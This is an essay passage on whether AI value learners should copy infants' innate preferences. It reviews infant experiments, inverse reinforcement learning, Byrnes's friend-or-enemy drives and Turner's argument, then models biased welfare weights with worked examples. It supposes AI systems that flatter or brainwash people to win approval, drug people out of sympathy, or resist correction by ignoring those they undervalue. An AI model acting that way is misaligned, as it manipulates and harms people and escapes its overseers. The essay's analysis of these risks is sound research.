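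Kinzler and Spelke report that infants look longer at female faces if their main caretaker is a woman, but may not if it is a man.

These findings are about how long infants look at faces, which may have little to do with which faces they like. *Modeling Infant i's Look on Trial t* followed infants at three, six and nine months and found no clear overall preference at three months. At that age, infants who usually took short looks favored faces of their own race, while those who usually took long looks favored faces of other races. At six and nine months, infants looked longer at faces of another race. As with the older infants in Catalonia, the longer looks probably reflect curiosity rather than liking.

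In *Research Themes*, researchers at UC Santa Cruz's DID Lab extend the learning account from looking preferences to discrimination. They hold that discriminatory tendencies are not present at birth and may arise because babies meet far more people from some groups than from others. They add that psychologists still know relatively little about how such early experience works.

### A network that learned to prefer helpers

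Learning could also explain the preference for helpers. Benton and Lapan (2021), in *Moral masters or moral apprentices?*, tested this with a connectionist model, a computer network of simple linked units that learns by adjusting the strength of the links. The model had a general ability to learn associations but no mechanism specific to morality. In five simulations, it reproduced the pattern of results in four studies by Hamlin and her colleagues, including the original hill experiment.

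Benton and Lapan suggest that babies first learn from watching people that those who coordinate their actions, such as two people carrying a table, also tend to interact. When babies then see a helper move in the same direction as the climber, they expect it to be the kind of individual that interacts. They don't expect this of a hinderer, because it pushes against the climber. On this account, a baby who reaches for the helper isn't making a moral judgment.

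The simulations show that infants could have learned the preference, but not that they did. The networks learned from experience their designers chose, which may differ from a baby's. The four studies also don't include the stolen-ball experiment. In one of them, 8-month-olds preferred characters who were nasty to wrongdoers, so a network of this kind can apparently favor an unkind character. To reproduce the choice of the thief, it would also have to learn that a victim's taste in food matters.

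Researchers who believe in an innate moral core take the objection seriously. Woo (2023) acknowledges in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* that it is unclear why infants prefer helpers, partly because the helper moves more in step with the protagonist than the hinderer does.

The newborn experiments are a problem for Benton and Lapan's explanation, which depends on extensive experience of how people act, because the babies were only five days old. But Geraci and colleagues acknowledge that the babies may have just liked watching balls that move in agreement with each other. If so, babies are born with an interest in coordinated movement, and a preference for helpers could develop from it.

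Studies of newborns seem unlikely to settle whether these preferences are built in or learned. To separate moral judgment from a liking for coordination, researchers need a story in which someone means well but fails, or moves in step with someone else for a bad purpose. Such stories are too complicated for a five-day-old. Older infants can follow them, but they may have learned their preferences in the months since birth.

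Researchers can control experience completely only with animals. Geraci and colleagues cite experiments on chicks that had never seen anything before the test. The chicks approached moving figures of two hens that faced each other rather than two that stood back to back, and in another experiment they seemed to avoid an aggressor more than its victim. So a brain can tell some kinds of social interaction apart without having seen any, but these experiments don't establish whether a human brain can. In *Neural selectivity for social interactions in the infant brain*, Mello, Serraille and colleagues (2026) showed infants figures moving toward or away from each other, and found that parts of the brain that respond to social interaction in adults also do so in infants. But those infants were six and ten months old, so they had already had months to see people interact.

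### Does meeting different people change the preference?

If infants learn to favor the people they are used to, infants used to many kinds of people should have weaker or broader preferences. Howard, Carrazza and Woodward (2014), in *Neighborhood Linguistic Diversity Predicts Infants’ Social Learning*, tested 19-month-olds who heard only English at home. An English speaker and a Spanish speaker each showed the children what to do with some objects, without using words to explain. Children from neighborhoods with more languages copied more of the Spanish speaker's actions.

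The researchers had no record of whom the children had met, and instead used the languages spoken in each family's zip code. The psychologist Hyesung Grace Hwang notes that they took income and population density into account, but that a zip code may reflect only the people a baby passes in the park or on the bus, not those she eats and plays with. Amanda Woodward, one of the three researchers, argued in the University of Chicago's *Diverse neighborhoods may help infants social learning* that the neighborhood matters even for infants who don't interact directly with speakers of other languages.

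In 2024, other researchers reported an experiment comparing the two kinds of exposure. Infants learned that a speaker of one language liked a food, and the researchers tested whether they expected a speaker of another language to like it too. Infants whose families and friends spoke a wider range of languages were more likely to expect this, but the diversity of their neighborhood made no difference. This conflicts with Woodward's view, unless copying a stranger depends on different experience from predicting what a stranger will eat. DeJesus and colleagues describe a similar result with bilingual babies, who seemed to expect people to share tastes in food whatever language they spoke.

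Copying someone or predicting her tastes is different from liking her, and the evidence on liking comes from older children. St. Pierre and Johnson (2026), in *Exploring individual differences in the development of sociolinguistic bias*, asked children to choose between friends with a local English accent and friends with a foreign one. The first experiment tested 194 children aged about four who heard English at least 70% of the time. They preferred the local accent, and the preference was stronger in older children and weaker in those who also heard other languages. The amount of experience they had with other accents made no difference.

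The second experiment tested 483 children aged three and a half to seven, who heard English at least half of the time. St. Pierre and Johnson conclude that the preference emerges by age three and rises most steeply at four to five. Girls showed it more strongly than boys. The amount of English the children heard did not predict the preference across the whole sample, but it did among those who heard English at least 70% of the time. This could mean that hearing a little of another language makes a difference and hearing more adds nothing. It could also be a chance result in a subgroup, although the first experiment found the same in children with that much exposure to English.

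The main evidence against an effect of exposure is Spence and colleagues' meta-analysis, in which exposure made no significant difference. It covers far more children than St. Pierre and Johnson's study, but it compares groups from studies that differ in many other ways, which could hide a weak effect. St. Pierre and Johnson compared children who all did the same task. Exposure to other languages probably has at most a modest effect on whom children like. It seems to have a clearer effect on whom infants will learn from and what they expect of people.

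Age is a better clue than exposure to whether the preferences are learned. The preference for local accents rises between the ages of three and five, whereas it should fall if children were born with their strongest biases and then grew out of them. The preference for friends of one's own race appears in the same period. Five-year-olds have spent more time in groups of children than three-year-olds have, and have had more time to notice which groups adults treat as important. An innate tendency that matures at four could produce the same rise, but it would have to mature differently in different places. DeJesus and colleagues report that by the age of nine, American children in both the North and the South think that northerners sound smart and southerners sound nice. Southern children who think so have learned a stereotype that another group is smarter than their own.

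### An inborn rule with a learned object

Babies in Paris and Boston preferred speakers of different languages, so they must learn which language to prefer. They could still be born with a general rule and learn the specifics from experience. A gosling, for example, hatches with a tendency to follow the first large moving thing it sees, and so learns to follow a particular individual, usually its mother.

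Many researchers on both sides could accept this. Wynn and colleagues write that group favoritism begins with "a simple preference for the familiar." DeJesus and colleagues conclude that experience shapes the specifics of children's preferences, but that children with very different experiences share a tendency to use language to organize the social world.

Infants might favor familiar people, or they might favor people who resemble them. We can't tell which from most babies, because they usually resemble the people who raise them. But infants who grow up among people of another race, or with a father as the main caretaker, look more at the kinds of faces they are used to. That makes sense, since a three-month-old has seen her parents' faces far more often than her own.

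The experiments with crackers and mittens are the main evidence that babies favor what resembles them, because both puppets were equally new to the baby and differed only in whether they agreed with her. These experiments are also the most in doubt, so the evidence for an inborn preference for those like oneself is considerably weaker than the evidence for an inborn preference for the familiar.

The rule "favor the familiar" can't be quite right, because White ten-month-olds took toys equally from a White and a Black woman. Speech seems to matter more to them than skin color, either because they evolved to attend to it or because they hear it before birth. Studying hearing babies whose deaf parents sign could help decide between these explanations. If these babies favor strangers who sign as their parents do over strangers who speak, the rule applies to whatever form of communication a baby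 grows up with, not to speech in particular.

Whatever the rule is, a few minutes of play can make a stranger familiar enough for a toddler to help. In some studies of toddlers' helpfulness, the child and the experimenter first play a game together, such as rolling a ball back and forth. Wynn and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing the game with a friendly greeting cut children's later helping by about half.

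Evidence can also override the rule. DeJesus and colleagues describe children who learned from a native speaker by default but switched to a foreign-accented speaker after the native speaker called a brush a "plate". Other children chose kind children with foreign accents as friends over native speakers who had pushed someone down on the playground. At least by that age, the preference behaves partly like a predictive prior about who is reliable and pleasant, which fits the information-seeking explanation.

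### Whom would a copied rule favor?

A value learner with an inborn rule rather than an inborn prejudice wouldn't start out hostile to anyone in particular. But its designer couldn't tell whom it will favor by inspecting it at the start, because that will depend on whom it meets.

Suppose two copies of a value learner read the same million conversations, half in English and half in Hindi, but one reads the English half first and the other reads the Hindi half first. If they only form beliefs from evidence, the order shouldn't matter, just as someone who sees five on-time buses and five late ones should end up equally confident in the bus service whichever came first. But if the copies attach to whoever they meet first, as a gosling does, one will favor English speakers and the other Hindi speakers. The only cause of the difference would be the file order, which an engineer may have chosen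 without thinking about it.

Infants may prefer the people they have seen most, rather than those they saw first. The studies of faces fit both rules equally well. If a learner favors the people it has met most, two copies that meet the same people in a different order end up alike, and later experience can change whom they favor. But a learner that read nine English conversations for every Hindi one would then favor English speakers only because they had written more. Researchers could separate the two rules by studying babies adopted from abroad, who hear one language first and later hear another far more.

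### People, dogs and pigs

One view, close to that of Wynn and colleagues, is that innate preferences must be narrow and culture then widens them. Favoring humans over animals is a good test of this view because every child belongs to the human species. If people start out narrow, young children should favor humans over other animals more strongly than adults do.

In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Matti Wilks, Lucius Caviola, Guy Kahane and Paul Bloom asked adults and children aged five to nine to choose between saving people and saving dogs or pigs, in varying numbers. Bloom was also among the researchers who argued that babies are more biased than adults. Almost all the adults would save one person rather than a hundred dogs or pigs. Children often chose several dogs over one person, and many valued a dog's life as much as a human's. They valued pigs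 less, but most still chose ten pigs over one person.

Wilks and colleagues conclude that the belief that humans matter far more than animals develops late and is probably learned from other people. So culture can narrow moral concern as well as widen it. The children's greater concern for dogs than for pigs also fits a preference for the familiar, since many more children live with a dog than with a pig.

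The adults in the study showed less concern for animals than the children did. This undermines the idea that a designer could make a value learner more generous simply by copying adults and leaving out whatever infants are born with. But the study doesn't show what children are born with. By the age of five they have heard hundreds of stories about talking animals, and may have learned their concern for animals from those. The study also doesn't show that young children are more impartial in general, since five-year-olds choose friends by race and accent.

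## What would the proposals for human-like priors in AI copy?

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that a value learner with nothing built in cannot work out people's values from what they do, however much behavior it observes. If they are right, a designer cannot avoid the question of what babies are born with by leaving priors out.

### One action, two opposite wishes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone act and infers what reward she is pursuing. Most versions assume that people pursue their rewards rationally, apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic ones, so the system has to infer both what a person wants and how well she pursues it.

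Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely. But he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet instead of folding, and there are two explanations:

1. Alice wants to win the money. She goes by the odds, and concludes that Bob's hand is weaker than hers.
2. Alice wants to flatter Bob by letting him win. She goes by his confidence, and concludes that he has the tens.

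The two wishes are opposites, but either would lead her to call, so a system that guesses the wrong one will help her do the reverse of what she wants.

Watching Alice play other hands would help, especially one in which she knows Bob's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even knowing what a person would do in every possible situation isn't enough to work out what they want. They write her behavior as π = p(R), where R is the reward function, which gives each action in each situation a score, and p is the planner, the procedure that turns those scores into actions. If calling scores 1 and folding scores 0, a planner that always picks the highest score will call. If calling scores −1 and folding still scores 0, a planner that always picks the lowest score will also call. The same reversal works for any person, so someone who competently pursues happiness behaves exactly like someone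 who wants misery and gets every decision backward.

Nobody would believe the second description, but Occam's razor, the preference for the simpler of two explanations, gives little reason to reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Flipping two signs adds very little to a program, so the backward description is about as simple as the sensible one, even though it seems needlessly complicated.

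Some absurd descriptions are probably even simpler. One is that the person wants nothing and happens to act as she does. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and so never makes a mistake. Programs for these need little more than a record of her behavior, which any description must be able to reproduce. A sensible description also has to specify her mistakes. For example, seeing an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine.

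The result holds only for programming languages in which simple operations, such as flipping a sign, take short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that sensible descriptions are more complex than the absurd ones. But the more worrying part of the result, that simplicity gives no way to tell a person's wishes from their opposite, does not depend on those arguments.

People do judge each other's wishes and mistakes, though, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation. They call these normative assumptions and think a value learner needs some too.

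Normative assumptions don't fit neatly into either kind of prior. An assumption about what people want is a belief about how things are, like a predictive prior, but watching people can't correct it. Suppose an employer hires only people with his own accent. He may want the best workers and wrongly believe that they all sound like him, or he may want to work with people like himself. A system that assumes people want to be fair would show him evidence about the applicants he rejected, and if he ignored it, the system could conclude that he is stubborn. A system that assumes people prefer others like themselves would find him more applicants with his accent. Nothing he did would prove either assumption wrong.

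This is a strong case for building in some prior, but not for any particular source of it. Armstrong and Mindermann hope to find a minimal set of assumptions. Their argument doesn't require those assumptions to come from babies, or the system to share the wishes it attributes to people.

### Starting a machine off like a child

In 1950, before the alignment problem was a topic of research, Alan Turing suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it, instead of trying to program an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, and he proposed teaching the machine partly through rewards and punishments. The machine would learn nearly everything. He proposed no built-in liking for anyone, whether similar to it or not, so any loyalties it had would come from its teachers.

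In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Brenden Lake and colleagues recommend giving machines "start-up software", meaning abilities that children have early in development. They focus on intuitive physics, which lets infants track objects over time and discount physically implausible paths, and intuitive psychology, the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. They argue that a machine that started with these abilities could learn the rest quickly from little data, as children do.

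Neither ability includes a preference for anyone. A machine with intuitive psychology could work out that a rabbit puppet wants its ball back without caring whether the rabbit gets it. The proposal also doesn't depend on whether babies are born with these abilities. If a machine needs to understand goals, building in that understanding is useful even if babies learn it in their first months.

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) tests whether machines can do some of what infants do when they watch others, including discerning the goals and preferences of the character being watched. A machine can recognize that a character prefers one toy to another without having any preference itself.

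### Abilities and preferences

A baby who chooses the helper in the helper-hinderer task needs the ability to see that the climber wants to reach the top, and that one character is helping while the other is getting in the way. She also needs a preference for the one who helps.

Being able to understand others doesn't guarantee a preference for those who are helpful or similar. Infants in the ManyBabies replication chose the helper about half of the time, but they may have understood the show and not cared who helped. A con man often understands what his victims hope for better than their friends do, without caring about them. A baby needs an ability to notice that a puppet likes the same food as she does, and also a preference to like the puppet for it.

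The warning about infants applies to copying their preferences. A value learner should still be able to recognize similarity and predict how people will respond to it. If it arranges medical appointments in Barcelona, for example, it should know that some patients would rather have a doctor who speaks Catalan. But it should not care less about patients who speak other languages.

Even so, uneven abilities can have some of the same effects as a biased preference. A system that gives everyone's welfare equal weight, but was trained to recognize distress on far more recordings in English than in Hindi, will help English speakers more often. Engineers can fix this by adding recordings of distressed Hindi speakers, but that wouldn't help if the system recognized the distress and gave it less weight.

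Of the proposals described here, only the 2023 proposal to hard-code moral principles into hardware draws on infants' preferences, citing their liking for helpers. Lake and colleagues draw on infants' abilities instead. The remaining proposals rely mainly on ideas about how human or mammalian brains come to value things.

### Copying how people come to have values

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered copying the process by which people acquire their values, instead of the values themselves. Many people care about a loved one's well-being for its own sake, but human DNA contains no concept of a person or of well-being. A child forms those concepts over several years, and something innate must then lead her to form values around them and not around other concepts, such as that of a flowerpot. A machine built this way would start with a few simple preferences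 and a disposition to acquire others from experience.

Bostrom doubted that engineers could copy the human disposition, because evolution had probably tailored it to the human brain. He also questioned whether an exact copy would be desirable, because he thought the human tendency to evil would be intolerable in a machine that could come to dominate the world. He suggested aiming for a machine that differs from people in particular ways, such as being more inclined to become altruistic and compassionate.

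He did not single out favoritism toward one's own group as something to remove, and his example suggests it would be hard to separate from the rest, because loving someone partly means caring about her more than about strangers.

Sarma and Hay begin with the emotions that humans share with other mammals. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), which builds on their work, divides human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. The mammalian part comes from affective neuroscience, which looks for emotions common to all mammals and the brain systems behind them. Dividing values this way is meant to make them easier for AI researchers to understand and use.

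If engineers use mammalian emotions only to describe what people value, the result is closer to a predictive prior. A machine can know that people, like rats, get angry when someone restrains them, without getting angry itself. If engineers gave the machine the emotions themselves, the prior would be evaluative, and some of those emotions would be unpleasant. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, whose work Sarma and Hay draw on, identified seven basic emotional systems, including rage and fear as well as care and play.

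None of Panksepp's seven systems is a preference for similar individuals, but an animal can still restrict its care to certain others. A ewe has a built-in tendency to care for a lamb, but she learns which lamb to care for by its smell within hours of its birth, and then drives other lambs away.

### Friends and enemies

The most detailed proposal comes from Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the research organization Astera. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he asks how to make a machine safe if it learns the way a human brain does. He divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with random connections and learns everything during the person's life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is specified by genes and supplies innate drives, such as the drive to eat when hungry. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*,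 by a writer who agrees with Byrnes, explains that a learning machine can learn almost anything, and that the steering subsystem determines what it has to learn.

In a machine, engineers would write the steering part themselves, as a reward function, and leave the rest to learning. Human social drives are one source of ideas, but they have both good and bad effects. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* lists spite alongside compassion, love and a sense of fairness among the results of innate drives.

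Byrnes attributes several of these drives to the friend-or-enemy circuit described in *Social drives 1*. He divides its rewards into four kinds, depending on whether the circuit is set to friend or enemy and whether the other person is thinking about the person receiving the reward.

| How my brain classes her | She is not thinking about me | She is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I like seeing her happy | Approval Reward: I like her to feel good about me |
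| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I like seeing her suffer | Provocation Reward: I like to upset her |

This is the closest that any of these proposals comes to an in-group term, but the circuit doesn't measure similarity. *Social drives 2* gives the example of two sisters whose parents have to choose one dinner for both. Alice prefers pizza and Beth prefers sushi. When Beth argues for sushi, she makes Alice more likely to have a worse evening, so Alice's brain moves Beth away from "friend" and toward "enemy". Byrnes acknowledges that he hasn't worked out in detail how this happens. On his account, Alice is annoyed because Beth is getting in her way, not because Beth is different. If each sister could order her own dinner, the difference in taste wouldn't matter.

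The babies' behavior in the stolen-ball experiment seems to need a different explanation. A rabbit that likes green beans is no threat to a baby who likes crackers, because neither wants the other's food. If the 14-month-olds did regard this rabbit as an enemy, something other than competition must have led them to. It could be disagreement itself, or something they have learned at family meals.

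The setting isn't fixed for each person, either. According to *Social drives 1*, we can switch mid-sentence from regarding someone such as Genghis Khan as an enemy to regarding him as a friend, depending on what we think about. Because we can partly control our attention, we partly choose whom we regard as an enemy.

In his July 2026 notes on human-like social drives, Byrnes writes that we probably don't want AI with teenage angst, bloodlust or a hunger for status. He suggests that engineers might leave out the two enemy rewards by always keeping the setting on "friend", though he is unsure whether the rest would work properly without them. He thinks sympathy for the victims and an ability to plan should be enough for a machine to stand up to bullies, without spite. He also sees no reason to give a machine several other human drives, including loneliness, lust and the drive to be feared.

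Byrnes would keep both sympathy and the desire for approval, because he thinks neither would be safe alone. A machine with only sympathy would want people to feel as good as possible, and might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Wanting approval leads people to take pride in being honest, follow norms and respect what others want, but a machine that wanted only approval might get it by flattery or brainwashing. In a comment on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes says he isn't claiming that giving AI a desire for approval is definitely a great plan. In the July notes, he says he expects even his favorite version to fail, but that every alternative he can think of seems worse.

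A machine with these drives also needs a way to recognize whom they apply to. Byrnes would use detectors for things like human faces and speech. If the detectors missed some people, the machine might care as little about them as most of us care about bacteria. If they responded too easily, it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. He would tune the detectors to respond to people but not to animals, so animals would be treated well to the extent that people want them to be.

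So Byrnes does define a group, but the machine is outside it. To keep the machine from favoring other machines, designers have to replace "those like me" with "humans" in the babies' rule. They are then no longer really copying babies, because they are choosing the group themselves.

Some researchers doubt that an AI needs human-like motives at all. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the motives only need to produce safe behavior in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. The essay acknowledges remaining problems, such as an AI finding a harmful plan that its principles don't quite rule out. But if the argument is right, designers could choose motives for their safety without first sorting the good human drives from the bad.

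### Could genes specify a bias?

There may be no innate preference for similar people to copy. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, a July 2022 post, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that genes can't directly specify most human values and biases.

He asks the reader to imagine engineers who want an AI to value trees. They can't write code in advance that counts the trees in the AI's model of the world, because that model doesn't exist before training, and they can't know where in the network the concept of a tree will end up, or in what form. The same problem applies to genes and a baby's brain. The baby learns what a family is, and her brain won't store that concept in a predictable place, so genes can't specify a circuit that becomes active whenever she thinks about her family or decides that someone has higher status than she does.

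But genes can specify circuits that respond to sensory input, because the eyes and ears connect to the brain in predictable ways. For instance, a circuit could detect cute faces and produce a reward.

Turner thinks people's concern for others can't depend only on a circuit that checks one place in the brain for the concept of a person, even if that concept usually ends up in roughly the same place. People who are blind from birth have brains that are organized very differently, so if concern depended only on such a circuit, they should lose much of it. He originally put the chance that genes can reach such concepts below 4%, raised it to about 8% after a conversation with another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%.

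To like a puppet because it shares her taste in food, a baby has to understand that puppets have tastes, that she has them too, and that hers match the puppet's. If Turner is right, genes can't directly specify a preference based on concepts like these. But a preference for voices like those she heard in the womb requires only hearing and memory. Turner's argument therefore fits the evidence from infants, where an inborn preference for the familiar looked more plausible than one for the similar.

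One objection from readers of the post was that brains didn't start from nothing. Animals had systems for regulating hunger and responding to danger long before they had a cortex, and the cortex learns to predict the signals those systems send. Thinking of a dangerous-looking man with a weapon sets off the body's old fear response, so genes may reach concepts that a person has learned. Turner agreed that he should have discussed the older systems, but asked what evidence there was that they reach abstract concepts.

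Another reader argued that a crude inborn detector can stand in for a concept until the brain learns it, as in imprinting, which leads a gosling to follow its mother. The reader suggested that people detect kinship in a similarly crude way, by how much of their brain's capacity they devote to understanding someone. That share grows with familiarity, and we are usually most familiar with our family. On this view, people feel more empathy for those they know well, even though genes don't encode the idea of a family or a group.

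Turner had already accepted that genes can make use of the senses, and he replied that the examples of imprinting depend on this. The disagreement is narrower than his title suggests, since both sides accept that genes can influence what people value through sensory cues and differ only over how precise that influence can be. The warning about AI holds even if the influence is imprecise, because an inborn rule that makes people care more about familiar faces and voices is parochial whether or not anyone is born with a concept of "us".

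*The heritability of human values* criticizes Turner's wider theory from the perspective of behavior genetics, the study of how much genes contribute to differences between people. But heritable differences in values don't refute the narrower claim. Genes that make one child more timid than another will give the two children different experiences, and so perhaps different values, without specifying any value directly.

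A commenter on that critique estimated it would take thousands of lines of code to describe our innate rewards, and millions or billions to describe everything an adult wants. By that estimate, much more of what we want comes from learning than from genes, but a rule for favoring familiar voices might need only a few of those thousands of lines.

Turner thinks his conclusion would be very good news for AI, because if people come to care about each other through simple rewards and ordinary experience, engineers may be able to guide a machine's values in a similar way. But it would also mean that there is rather little innate to copy. Byrnes, who also thinks innate drives must be fairly simple, warns that human social instincts have always operated in people who grew up in human bodies and human cultures. The same drives might produce something quite different in a machine without that background.

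Engineers also have options that genes lack. After training a network, they can look for the part that represents a concept and attach a reward to it, which is one of the methods Byrnes considers for human emotions. They may not find it, but they can also label examples by hand. A company could therefore train an AI to care more about citizens of its own country, even if no baby could be born with such a bias.

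## What would an in-group preference do inside a system that learns values?

According to the fourth premise, an infant's in-group preference would make a value learner worse, and further learning would not remove the preference. Whether that is true depends on how strong the preference is and what the system can learn.

### A weight for each individual

Suppose a system adds up everyone's welfare, but gives each individual a weight of a + b·s, where s is how similar the individual is to the system, from −1 (least similar) to 1 (most similar). The weight of someone halfway between is a, and b is the strength of the preference for similar individuals. In the table, a stays at 0.5 while b increases.

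| b | Weight of someone like me (s = 1) | Weight of someone in between (s = 0) | Weight of someone unlike me (s = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

This system might run the water supply for two villages during a drought, with people like it in the first village and people unlike it in the second. If b is 0.25, the system sends a tank of water to the second village only if the water would do more than three times as much good there. If b is 0.5, the second village's thirst has no effect on where the water goes. If b is 1, harm to the second village counts as a gain. When its people lose 10 units of welfare to thirst, the system's total goes up by 5, so it would cut off their water even if the water then ran unused into the sea.

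Favoritism therefore becomes approval of harm once b exceeds a. The system then counts harm to anyone whose similarity is below −a/b as a gain. In the last row of the table, that threshold is −0.5. Only the ratio of a to b matters, because doubling both doubles every weight and changes none of the system's choices.

Favoritism can do a lot of damage without becoming spite. If b is 0.4, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the system will take water that does 8 units of good in the second village and use it to do 1 unit of good in the first. Favoritism and spite differ most when water is plentiful, because abundance reduces the harm from favoritism but not from spite. Once the first village has all the water it can use, a system with b at 0.4 sends the rest to the second village, while a system with b at 1 pours it away.

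If a baby likes puppets that share her tastes, that implies only that b is above zero. For her to welcome harm to the other puppets, b would have to be larger than a, and the evidence for that in infants comes from a single article. So a designer who copied only the preference for similar others, the better-supported half of the first premise, would get favoritism of unknown strength.

### Weights learned from other people

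In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) model how children come to weigh one person's interests against another's, and suggest building machines that learn values in the same way. A person in their model has weights for six principles: self, kin, in-group, all people, reciprocity with people who cooperate with her directly, and reciprocity within a wider cooperative community, such as friends of friends. Another person's welfare counts for the sum of the weights of the principles that apply to him. If she gives 0.2 to all people and 0.3 to her in-group, a stranger from another group counts for 0.2 and a stranger from her own group counts for 0.5.

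This corresponds to a = 0.35 and b = 0.15 in the simpler formula. The six weights are always positive and sum to one, so b can never be larger than a. Group loyalty can therefore reduce the weight of outsiders almost to zero, but not below it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add a separate term for her feelings about particular people, which can be negative, and in their simulations they set hatred at −1. If she hates a man from the other group that much, his weight is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and harm to him counts as a gain.

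The learner first works out other people's weights from their choices. In the simulations, agents chose whether to give up some welfare so that someone else could gain more, or which of two others should receive a benefit. The learner assumed that members of a group have similar weights, so a few choices by one member were evidence about all of them. Because it mostly saw its own kin and group, it inferred their weights quickly but remained uncertain about the other group's. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim et al., 2018) extends the framework to moral dilemmas with two options. At this stage the learner only has beliefs about what others value, and it could stop there without sharing any of those values.

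The learner then sets its own weights in two ways. One is external alignment, in which it moves its weights toward those of the people it values, giving more influence to those it values more. Suppose a girl values her mother at 0.9 and her uncle at 0.3, and that her mother gives the in-group a weight of 0.6 and her uncle gives it 0.2. The girl's best compromise is the weighted average, (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) / 1.2 = 0.5. If this leads her to care about other members of the group, their weights enter the average too. A learner that starts with only an attachment to a parochial caregiver will become parochial.

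In internal alignment, the learner changes its weights to fit its feelings about individuals. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of a father who treats gay people as an out-group and then discovers that his child is gay. He may resolve the conflict by giving less weight to that division and more to people in general. But he might also make an exception for his child, or love the child less.

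To see how values change over generations, the researchers simulated a society of 20 agents in two groups that started out parochial. In each generation, some agents became attached to someone other than their caregiver. When a quarter of agents did so and chose that person at random, impartial principles dominated after three generations. When they chose people in proportion to how often they met them, and so mostly from their own group, the parochial weights lasted about ten generations. Without internal alignment, the weights hardly changed however many attachments formed.

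Impartial societies were more stable. When agents in one of them formed attachments mostly to their own kin and group, their values did not narrow, because a principle that covers everyone already covers the people they are attached to. But in other simulations, a learner that came to hate someone did narrow its weights.

These results follow from the model's assumptions, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say that their specific implementation is unlikely to be fully correct. Still, the results suggest that copying the values of the people around it would not be enough for a value learner to change a parochial society. Such a system has only external alignment, which did not change parochial societies in the simulations.

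### When experience corrects a prior

A system can also favor insiders because it has a mistaken belief about outsiders. Suppose an AI that books plumbers for a landlord starts out expecting plumbers from outside its usual circle to be unreliable. It represents this belief as Beta(2, 8), a distribution that describes uncertainty about a proportion, here the share of jobs outsiders do well. This is as if it had already seen outsiders do 2 jobs well and 8 badly, so it estimates their reliability at 0.2.

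In fact, outsiders do 70% of jobs well. After 10 jobs, of which 7 go well, the AI's estimate is (2 + 7)/(10 + 10) = 0.45. After 100 jobs, it is 72/110, or about 0.65, so ordinary experience has nearly corrected a badly wrong prior. The correction is slower if the AI held the belief more firmly. If it had started with Beta(200, 800), its first estimate would also have been 0.2, but after 100 jobs it would have reached only about 0.25.

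If the AI always books the plumber it expects to do best, it will hire only insiders, and its estimate for outsiders will stay at 0.2. Suppose it starts with Beta(8, 2) for insiders, who are also reliable 70% of the time. Its estimate for them falls from 0.8 toward 0.7 but stays far above 0.2, so it never calls an outsider. This would happen even if outsiders did 90% of jobs well, and the landlord would then get worse work. If the AI gave one job in 20 to an outsider regardless of its estimates, it would learn that outsiders were better after about 26 of those jobs, or roughly 500 jobs altogether.

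If the preference is a mistaken belief, learning would remove it, as long as the system meets the people it is mistaken about. Contact also mattered in the simulated societies, where agents who mostly met their own group took much longer to widen their concern.

### Why facts leave a weight alone

Learning more about the two scraped knees didn't change how much the father minded each child's pain. Similarly, if the system that runs the water supply gives the second village zero weight, it will distribute the water the same way even if its sensors measure exactly how thirsty the people there are.

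Evidence counts against a belief when it is more likely if the belief is false than if it is true. When outsiders do a job well, that counts against the AI's belief that they are unreliable, because reliable people are more likely to do good work. But a village is equally likely to be thirsty whether the AI gives its welfare a weight of 0.5 or 0. The weight isn't a claim about the village, so nothing the AI's sensors detect can count against it.

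This changes if the system treats the weight as uncertain, for example as an estimate of how much its users think the second village should count. Suppose it is 80% confident that they care only about the first village and 20% confident that they care about both equally. It watches users decide where to send water that would do more good in the second village. If people act on their real values nine times out of ten, users who care about both villages equally are nine times as likely to send the water there as users who care only about the first. Seeing one choice to send it there cuts the system's confidence that its users care only about the first village from 80% to 31%, and a second cuts it to under 5%.

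However, the system is learning what its users value, and they might care only about the first village. Its confidence in the unequal weights would then rise, and it would be right about its users. Making a weight uncertain lets people correct it but doesn't guarantee that the corrected weight will be fair.

The system also has to decide whose choices count as evidence. In external alignment, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues have the learner give people influence in proportion to how much it values them. Someone it values at zero has no influence on what it comes to value. Worse, if it values someone negatively, the formula rewards it for holding different values from theirs. If the system learned this way, the people in the second village could not teach it that they matter, however clearly they expressed it. An in-group preference can therefore prevent its own correction by determining whom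 the system learns from.

This supports the second half of the premise for weights that the system treats as fixed and weights that control whom it listens to, but not for every kind of preference. The system would be much more correctable if its designer let it be uncertain about its weights and decided separately whose views it should learn from.

### Who is "like me" for an AI?

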